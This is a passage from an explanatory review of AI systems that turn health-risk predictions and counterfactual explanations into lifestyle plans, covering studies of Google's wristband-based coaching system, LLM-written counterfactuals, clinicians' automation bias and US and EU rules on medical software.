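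One reason for caution is that, in this equation, the predicted effect of extra walking on a patient's pulse depends partly on how her two most recent weeks happened to differ. Real weeks always differ a little, but if her codes for those weeks were identical, the bracket would be zero, and the forecast would stay flat for 12 weeks whether she walked 4,000 steps a day or 14,000.

The training data are also observational. People with flu walk less and have a faster pulse, so a model trained on many such cases could learn that walking less raises the pulse. Lee and colleagues accept that the forecasts reflect associations "rather than guaranteed causal treatment effects", and list illness, stress, and changes in diet or medication as factors that could distort the forecasts.

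### Ranking by benefit and effort

The system next forecasts many combinations of steps, sleep and exercise for each person, including one in which nothing changes. The benefit of a combination is the difference between the health age it leads to after 12 weeks and the health age with no change. This is the right comparison, because some people's health age would drift up or down anyway. Effort depends on how far each habit would move from its present level $b_k$ to the proposed level $c_k$:

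$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{benefit}}{1 + E}, \qquad E = \sum_k \left(\frac{c_k - b_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

$\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that habit in the person's own record. It has a minimum of 500 steps, 15 minutes of sleep or 10 minutes of exercise, because otherwise any change would look impossibly hard for someone with very regular habits. The system drops combinations that gain 0.1 years or less and ranks the rest.

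For the example patient, each extra 1,000 steps a day is worth 0.61 years until she reaches 9,000. The table does not include any effect on her pulse.

| Extra steps a day | Gain in health age | Score if her steps vary by 1,000 | Score if her steps vary by 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 years | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 years | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 4,000 | 2.4 years | 0.14 | 0.49 |

When the benefit grows in proportion to the change in a single habit, a change of one standard deviation always scores highest. The ranking therefore tends to favor changes of a size the person has managed before, which is a sensible starting point for a coach. In one published case, a plan worth 1.3 years ranked first, ahead of the largest available gain of 6.7 years, because that person's habits varied little.

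But variation can have causes other than flexibility. If a patient walks 6,000 steps a day in good weeks and 2,000 when her knees flare up, the bad weeks make her standard deviation large, so the formula implies that she can easily walk more. A clinician who asked about her knees would conclude that walking more would be hard for her.

### Safety limits and the written plan

Lee and colleagues describe a "firewall" between actions and outcomes. The system may recommend only steps, sleep and exercise, and treats resting heart rate, active minutes and health age as results. The same distinction between actions and biomarkers separates advice from a counterfactual explanation, and it keeps the system from advising a patient to lower her pulse. Lee and colleagues write that the LLM's instructions enforce the firewall, but the instructions they publish contain no explicit rule for it. The separation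 seems to come mainly from the options the LLM receives, each of which is a change in habits with its projected effects.

The other limits are fairly loose. Sleep targets stop at nine hours, and step targets have no fixed ceiling. The LLM's instructions describe every option as within the person's own highest level of the past 24 weeks, and call for cycling, swimming or other joint-friendly movement where appropriate. The LLM receives age, sex, BMI and wristband data, but no record of diagnoses, drugs or falls. These inputs would not allow any of the checks on the example patient's blood pressure drug, so a clinic would need separate guideline-checking software for them.

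The LLM, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, then receives up to three options, one centred on sleep, one on movement and one on both. It writes 500 to 700 words in a warm tone, without technical terms, and invites the person to choose. The plan has three four-week phases, called Foundation, Build and Sustain. It includes techniques from habit research, such as attaching a new habit to an existing one and deciding in advance what to do on a bad day.

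The result lists actions and amounts in order, but the instructions do not require a review date, a symptom that should make the person stop, or anyone to contact. These omissions matter little for a healthy 45-year-old who wants to walk more, though a clinic would have to add the missing items for a patient at risk.

### What the coaches and clinicians thought

To test whether the forecasts improved the plans, Lee and colleagues had the same LLM write two plans for each person. Both plans had the same length and layout and used the same wristband history, but only one also used the health age and the forecasts. They sampled 50 people from five groups with different habits, and dropped one case because its two plans were identical.

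Five certified lifestyle coaches and five board-certified clinicians each reviewed all 49 remaining pairs without knowing which plan was which. That produced 245 comparisons from each profession.

| | With forecasts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches: better plan overall | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Coaches: person more likely to stick to it | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Coaches: compares changing habits with carrying on as before | 73.5% | 5.7% |
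| Coaches: easy to understand | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Clinicians: within safe exercise intensity | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Clinicians: statements about the body correct | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Clinicians: biologically plausible in 12 weeks | 86.1% | 81.6% |

The coaches preferred the forecast-based plans overall, but to different degrees. One coach chose them 98% of the time and another only 53%, so five different coaches might have given a noticeably different average. The largest difference in the table is the least surprising, because the LLM wrote the plans in the second column without a forecast of what would happen if the person carried on as before, so those plans could hardly make the comparison. The rating shows that coaches like to see such a comparison in a plan, whether or not its numbers are right.

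The forecasts had no detectable effect on safety, because the small difference in safe intensity could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were also rating plans for people whose medical histories the system had not been given. Coaches similarly commented that wristband data leave out work schedules, caring duties and access to places to exercise.

The researchers also had the LLM that wrote the plans judge 2,613 pairs. It preferred the forecast-based version 98.2% of the time, far more often than the human coaches did. A clinic that relied on such an automated review alone would overestimate how much better its new plans were.

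### Needless steps and optimistic gains

The coaches were least convinced by plans for people who already walked a lot but slept too little. They preferred the forecast-based plan in only 60% of these comparisons, which could be due to chance. Some plans included even more steps for people averaging 10,000 to 14,000 a day, because their best weeks had exceeded 16,000. The coaches thought this distracted from the advice to sleep more.

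Lee and colleagues had set no upper limit on step targets. The health age stops improving at 9,000 steps, but extra walking can still change the forecasts of heart rate and active minutes. They now suggest a limit that depends on how active the person already is.

The second failure concerned people who walked little, slept badly and were overweight. Clinicians thought some of the projected gains, of 4 to 5 years of health age in 12 weeks, were too optimistic. In this group, they rated the forecast-based plans as biologically plausible 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the others.

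The formula explains much of this. The people from this group in the review averaged about 3,400 steps a day, 5.3 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 69. With weights corrected for overlap, those averages add about 4.4 years to their age. With uncorrected weights they add 7.8 years, close to the reported average of 8.0, so the review appears to have used the uncorrected weights. With those weights, each extra 1,000 steps a day takes off 1.28 years, so 3,000 to 4,000 extra steps take off 4 to 5 years. The corrected weights would cut the gain from walking by more than half.

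The remaining problem is that the formula applies the whole difference in risk as soon as the step count changes, even though the hazard ratio for steps comes from comparing people who habitually walk different amounts. A woman who has walked 8,000 steps a day for three months does not yet have the body of someone who has done so for ten years. Lee and colleagues propose limiting how fast the projected benefit can grow, which is equivalent to the speed limits in the example patient's schedule.

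The researchers generated these plans from old records, and no one has followed any of them. "More likely to stick to it" is the coaches' guess. The researchers call for randomised trials to find out whether people keep to the plans and become healthier.

### Letting the patient answer back

A coach can ask whether a plan suits the patient's life. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) presents a chatbot that adapts counterfactual explanations of heart disease risk to the patient's replies. A neural network predicts the risk from survey answers, DiCE searches for changes to inputs that patients can influence, and GPT-4 Turbo explains the result. If a patient says a suggestion is impractical, the chatbot looks for another. Charts beside the conversation compare the patient's values with recommended ranges, and the patient can change a value to see the new risk.

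The conversation starts from a prediction, and the model that makes it may be weak. Its reported accuracy is 91.4% on survey data covering 319,796 people, but only about 9% of them had heart disease, so a program that called everyone healthy would be about as accurate.

The design guidelines include a guardrail, a set of fixed rules that corrects the counterfactuals before the patient gets them. In the researchers' example, a search might suggest less exercise for an overweight young patient at risk of diabetes, much as some counterfactuals in the Italian and Canadian diabetes study included a higher BMI. A simple rule against lowering exercise for such patients prevents this error.

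A rule against reducing exercise needs exceptions. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that a medical expert might advise less activity because of a specific health concern. Their paper also describes the opposite error, recommending intensive running to an 80-year-old with heart conditions, which the rule would allow. Handling either case requires facts about the patient that a general survey may not contain. The guidelines also use a second LLM to judge whether each recommendation is practical, which may catch some of these cases.

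The researchers tested the chatbot on 34 people, with an average age of 28, who played patients. They had some knowledge of heart disease risk but no technical knowledge of AI. Of the 34, 28 correctly identified what was driving a patient's risk, 32 found ways to lower it and 30 worked out the effect of a given change. Each task took two to three minutes. No comparison group used the charts without the chatbot, so the study can't show how much the conversation helped. The participants also didn't have to act on the advice.

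The 14 participants with little experience of chatbots did worse on the tasks than the other 20. Only about 29% of them checked the chatbot's answers against the charts, compared with 65% of the experienced users, and they rarely asked detailed follow-up questions. But they trusted the chatbot at least as much as the experienced users did. One participant trusted it because they "did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". A patient in that position would probably accept a bad plan as readily as a good one, so a clinic can't rely on patients to catch the chatbot's errors during the conversation.

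### When the LLM invents the change

In the Google system and the heart disease chatbot, a separate program chooses the change and the LLM explains it. SenseCF has the LLM choose the change. It gives a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family the patient's record and the prediction, and asks for a small, realistic change that would reverse the prediction. The instructions forbid changes to inputs such as age and sex. The table shows the results on 918 heart disease records. The researchers used nine inputs and designed interventions on five. NICE is a method that looks for nearby records with the desired outcome.

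| Method | Share that reversed the prediction | Inputs changed, on average | Within the range of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, no examples | 88% | 7.9 | 97% |
| LLM, three examples | 97% | 5.2 | 98% |
| DiCE | 60% | 2.3 | 100% |
| NICE | 85% | 2.5 | 100% |

The LLM was best at reversing the prediction, but it changed far more of the record. If only five inputs were open to change, an average of 7.9 changes means that it often altered inputs that should have stayed fixed. The written instruction evidently did not prevent this. An ordinary program can compare the old record with the new one and reject any change to a fixed input, and a clinic that uses LLM-written counterfactuals should run that check on every one.

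On the stress data, the version with three examples scored 99% both for reversing the prediction and for staying within the data. Soumma and colleagues also added the altered records to the training data, which improved some classifiers by several points, about as much as records from older methods did. This is a reasonable use because a training record doesn't have to be good advice for anyone.

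The figures were much lower on a harder test in *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which gave six LLMs 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. After answering each question, a model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a particular different answer correct, then answer the new version. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). The best model, Google's MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly.

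The researchers sorted the failures into four kinds. Some changes left the answer as it was, some altered too many details, and some gave the new answer without a clinical reason. The rest were in a form the program couldn't read.

The two studies' results differ so much partly because their tasks do. SenseCF only needs to push a record across one threshold and can change many inputs to do so, while the exam test required a small change that led to one specific answer. That answer was the first alternative on the list, so for some questions no small change may have led to it. The models are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The exam result is therefore more useful as evidence that answering correctly and knowing what would change the answer are separate skills than as a measure of what current LLMs can do.

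The same study added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to each question, in six versions, and the LLMs changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these changes may be harmless, because LLMs can vary their answers anyway. Also, if a question did not open by describing the patient, the added sentence gave an age of 45, which makes no sense for a case about a newborn. A clinic can still run a similar test on its own plans by changing only the patient's stated race and checking whether the advice stays the same.

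### Plausible and appropriate

SenseCF counts an altered record as plausible if its values fall within the ranges found in the data. By that standard, a systolic pressure of 170 is plausible for the example patient, because many people have one. Even a stricter test, such as checking whether the whole record resembles a real person's, would show only that similar people exist. Whether a change is clinically appropriate for her depends on her other illnesses, her drugs, how the change is made and how quickly.

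Two examples from the exam study show that a plausible change can be useless as advice. In one, a man weighing 50 kg needed a first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and the LLM had to change the case so that twice the dose would be correct. It changed his weight to 100 kg. The arithmetic is right, and the automated judge, also an LLM, scored the change 4 out of 5 for plausibility. The change explains the dose very well but would be absurd as advice. In the other example, an LLM changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, which left the diagnosis unchanged. The judge gave this 5 out of 5, since a 24-year-old woman is as realistic as a 24-year-old man.

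No clinician rated either study's counterfactuals. In the exam study, GPT-4o mini judged 837 of the 900 changes and was also one of the six models tested. Purkayastha and colleagues say their results can support safety screening but do not show that any model is ready for clinical use.

An LLM's numbers can also change between runs. When Lee and colleagues had an LLM estimate people's health age directly from the measurements their formula uses, three runs on the same person typically differed by 2.7 years, even at a setting meant to limit variation. That is more than the gain predicted for some of their plans. As with guideline rules, it is safer to let ordinary code calculate the numbers and use the LLM only for the wording.

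For the example patient, the LLM would receive the finished schedule and turn it into something like this:

> **Exercise.** From Monday 11 January, cycle or do water exercise for 50 minutes a week, split over as many days as you like. Add 10 minutes each week until you reach 150, which should be around 22 March. If your knees still hurt the day after exercise twice in a row, go back to the previous week's amount. If you faint or fall, ring the clinic the same day. Your nurse will go through this with you on 12 April.

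This passage has all six parts. Before it goes out, a program can check that every number and date matches the schedule and that every stopping rule is included. The nurse has to ask the patient whether she owns a bicycle or can get to a pool before the plan starts, because the program can't check that.

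## The clinician's review, and what studies with clinicians and patients found

The example patient's doctor has to approve her plan before it goes out. This review is the last check, and the only one that can use facts missing from her record, such as how steady she looked when she stood up. It protects her only if the doctor notices an error and changes the plan. Some researchers have tested whether clinicians notice errors, but many have only asked clinicians or patients what they think of an explanation.

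### Four outcomes

A good opinion of a plan is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative about health.

| Outcome | For the example patient | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the plan | She finds it friendly and would recommend it | Ratings |
| Understanding it | She knows to ring the clinic the same day if she faints | Questions with right and wrong answers |
| Following it | She exercises 150 minutes a week by 22 March | A wristband, a diary, pharmacy records |
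| Being healthier | Fewer women like her develop diabetes than without the plan | A randomised trial lasting years |

A patient can like a plan that she has misunderstood. She can also follow a plan faithfully without benefiting, as happened to patients who took the HDL-raising drug evacetrapib.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions researchers have asked users. In one study, clinicians rated whether a tool "helps me in making safe clinical decisions". Their ratings record opinions about safety, and to measure safety itself, a researcher would have to give clinicians cases with known errors and count the unsafe decisions. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, object to treating satisfaction as trust, because an explanation can sound plausible but misdescribe the model, leaving a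 doctor with misplaced confidence.

### What clinicians and patients want to see

Counterfactuals are only one way to explain a risk score. An attribution explanation gives the amount by which each input raised or lowered the prediction, such as the 0.45 that the example patient's HbA1c adds to her z. A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same whatever the other inputs are.

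In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared all three explanations in a study of 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. A neural network predicted which hospital patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, participants ranked the five measurements they thought most important. They then saw the explanations one at a time, in random order, and could change their ranking after each. They also rated their agreement with statements from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly).

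| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand how the model predicts | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Measurements re-ranked after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did slightly better on every measure. In a questionnaire at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were small enough to be due to chance. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 wanted counterfactuals among them.

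The comparison also slightly favoured attribution. The attribution display usually contained more information, because it showed the five most influential measurements plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule.

Brown and colleagues did not ask anyone for a diagnosis or a treatment, so the study has no accuracy results. All five patients also looked high-risk to an expert, so extra trust in the prediction was reasonable. The study can't show whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a wrong prediction, but Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of wrong predictions led to worse decisions.

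Their example of a counterfactual explanation also shows why a doctor should not read one as advice. In the example, the patient has a lower heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply, and higher blood pressure. A patient who needs less oxygen is usually less ill, so the prediction is sensible. But hospital staff control the oxygen supply, and turning it down to improve the score could kill the patient.

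Patients may value counterfactuals more than doctors do. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged AI explanations of clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were. Perhaps "if your pressure had been 121" sounds like advice on what to do. If so, the people who like counterfactuals most are also the most likely to misread them this way. The stand-ins did not have to act on the explanations, so their satisfaction belongs on the first line of the table of outcomes.

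An older study, *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and Stiglic, 2023), also tested understanding. Its dashboard showed a patient's diabetes risk, how the patient's measurements compared with recommended ranges and with other patients, which factors mattered most, and a list of recommendations. DiCE produced the recommendations, using only inputs that a patient can influence.

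Eleven health professionals, mostly with nursing backgrounds, first tried a mock-up of the dashboard. Most relied on their own medical knowledge to suggest actions. They wanted to know about patients' diet and current drugs, which it left out, and one called the recommendations "a general suggestion for everyone".

Next, 45 professionals and 51 people with diabetes used a working version and answered questions online. All 45 professionals could suggest a suitable way to lower a patient's risk, but 14 of them could not fully justify it from the dashboard. Of the 51 patients, 45 gave a suitable answer, but only 23 justified it fully. Patients over 50 had the most trouble. Although 48 of the 51 patients were positive about using the dashboard, many of them did not fully understand it.

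The patients also relied more on the recommendations, and 35 of them used the list to choose an action. Most professionals found the comparison with recommended ranges more useful for choosing one.

Each recommendation was labelled "easy" or "difficult". For a measurement, "easy" meant a change of no more than 10%. By that rule, the example patient's combined change would be easy, since it lowers her weight and blood pressure by about 7% each and her HbA1c by about 2%. But she and her doctor had thought the weight and blood pressure targets were out of reach within a year. The rule applies the same 10% limit to every measurement, however hard each one is to change, and patients who trust the label may blame themselves when an "easy" change proves hard.

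### Clear explanations and weak advice

An LLM that explains a patient's risk well can still give poor advice about it. The Swedish study *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 30,021 people with heart failure to predict who would die within a year, and so identify patients who might do better with care at home. GPT-4.1 then answered four questions about each patient. A clinician who had helped to develop the method scored GPT-4.1's answers for ten synthetic patients from 1 to 5.

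| Question | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the risk prediction? | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| How do I interpret the cost curves? | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| How can the prediction become more certain? | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| How can future risks be reduced? | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The cost curves show how the benefits and burdens for patients and hospitals change with the decision threshold. Scores fell as the questions moved from the prediction to what to do about it. The clinician called the answers on reducing risk unrealistic and often ungrounded, and disliked orders phrased with "must" and "shall".

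Two outside specialists, in emergency medicine and cardiology, reviewed the same ten patients. They were mostly positive and felt confident about using the explanations. Three reviewers and ten invented patients are too few for firm conclusions, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the LLMs of late 2026. But the LLM worked only from its instructions and the patient's data, without a guideline, which would limit a stronger LLM too. The lowest-scoring question is the one that a patient's plan has to answer.

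### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

The main threat to a clinician's review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

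| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI did not exist, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from one. Even so, experts' accuracy fell from four in five with good suggestions to less than half with bad ones.

A risk label often gives a doctor much less evidence to judge from than a mammogram gives a radiologist. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could discover from experience that such a label was wrong. In the study, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug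 and 20% recovered without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

They treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. With 30 patients in each group, the meaningless label meant that about ten fewer of the others were treated and five fewer recovered. When asked to rate the drug's effect from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other. They had left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug.

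In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians again failed to realise it. Vinas and colleagues gave the physicians no medical history that could have raised doubts, and did not test whether a label from a human colleague would mislead doctors as much. Doctors in a clinic have more information but slower feedback, since they may wait years to learn whether a patient develops diabetes.

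Two studies examined whether explanations help people spot AI errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation types tested. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger experiment on skin conditions with nearly 800 people. For lay people, an LLM's explanation improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

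Experienced primary care physicians kept to their own judgment when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially when it came with an explanation. The example patient's doctor should therefore write down her own advice before opening the proposed plan. This takes a minute or two, and she can then check any differences between the two plans.

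Accuracy may also have little to do with how much doctors trust a tool. *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary AI systems. A familiar interface, agreement among colleagues and a good explanation each raised trust by more than 0.6 points, while stated accuracy raised it by 0.1. The study did not test real systems, but a clinic can expect its doctors to grow more comfortable with a program over time, whether or not its accuracy justifies this.

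### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also trust a program too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary infection. They then gave each physician a further result, described either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test of the same accuracy. The physicians changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI.

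Clinicians can harm patients by distrusting every suggestion from an accurate tool. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first disagreed with an AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 379. When they rejected it, they were right in only 33 of 104. Overall, the AI's help corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

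Neither kind of error is much evidence about ordinary consultations, where doctors know the patient and have more information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for an appointment with a specialist. The researchers tried to identify which patients had used the chatbot from the doctors' notes alone, and did barely better than chance. They take this as evidence that doctors did not copy its assessments, although the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

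Legal risk can also discourage doctors from overruling software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who depart from an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. They also wanted to know how to act on an AI's output, while the experts emphasised technical details and performance figures.

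If the example patient's doctor lowers the dose that the software proposed, writing down the reason protects both doctor and patient. The clinic can also check how well its doctors catch mistakes by occasionally adding a test plan with a deliberate error, such as a higher dose for an invented patient who has just fainted, and counting how many doctors notice it. If doctors miss three in ten of these errors, about three in ten similar errors in real plans probably reach patients. The clinic has to remove the test plans before any can go out.

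### Following a plan and becoming healthier

No randomised trial appears to have given patients plans built from counterfactual explanations and measured whether their health improved. The studies with clinicians and patients measured only whether people liked or understood what they were shown, or what they decided about invented cases. The coaches who rated Google's plans only guessed how well people would follow them, and the seven clinicians in the Italian and Canadian survey judged targets that nobody had tried to reach.

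The trials of lifestyle courses support the actions in the example patient's plan, but they do not show whether having a computer choose and word them adds any benefit.

A trial that compared such plans with no help would be fairly small. If the plans cut the five-year risk of diabetes from 30% to 20%, about 290 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a clinic can already offer a lifestyle course. If the course alone cut the risk to 20% and a personalised plan cut it to 18%, a trial comparing the two would need about 6,000 people in each group.

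Researchers could get an earlier answer by measuring weight after a year, since trials have linked weight loss through a lifestyle course with fewer cases of diabetes. The model's risk score would be a poor substitute, because the plan's designers chose the changes to lower it. A plan could lower the score by raising HDL, for example.

### When the law requires a clinician

In the United States, much depends on who receives the advice. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

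- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that sent the example patient's plan to her doctor, with the guideline rule behind each step, could meet all four conditions. If it sent the same plan directly to her, it would fail the third condition and count as a device. A counterfactual explanation alone probably would not meet the fourth, because it describes how the score would change but gives no medical grounds for the advice.

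The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. The 2022 version did not exempt programs from device rules if they offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce those rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Wellness software is the main way to reach patients without a clinician. The law exempts programs from the rules for devices if they encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. The FDA's wellness guidance, also revised in January 2026, extends to low-risk products that mention a well-accepted link between healthy habits and a chronic disease. An app could therefore tell the patient that walking more may help reduce her risk of type 2 diabetes, but it would need to meet the device rules if it told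 her to start an ACE inhibitor.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software that a professional can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, in force for new products since May 2021, software intended to predict, prevent or treat disease counts as a medical device whether a doctor or a patient uses it. The regulation does not cover lifestyle and well-being software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent body's approval before sale, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

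The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this approval. Makers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use it must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. For medical devices, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

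The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and independence, but it does not require a doctor to approve every plan. Vinas and colleagues read it more strictly, to mean that AI cannot operate autonomously in health care.

Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under official guidance, token human involvement is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. A doctor who approved 200 plans in an afternoon without opening them would probably not meet this standard.
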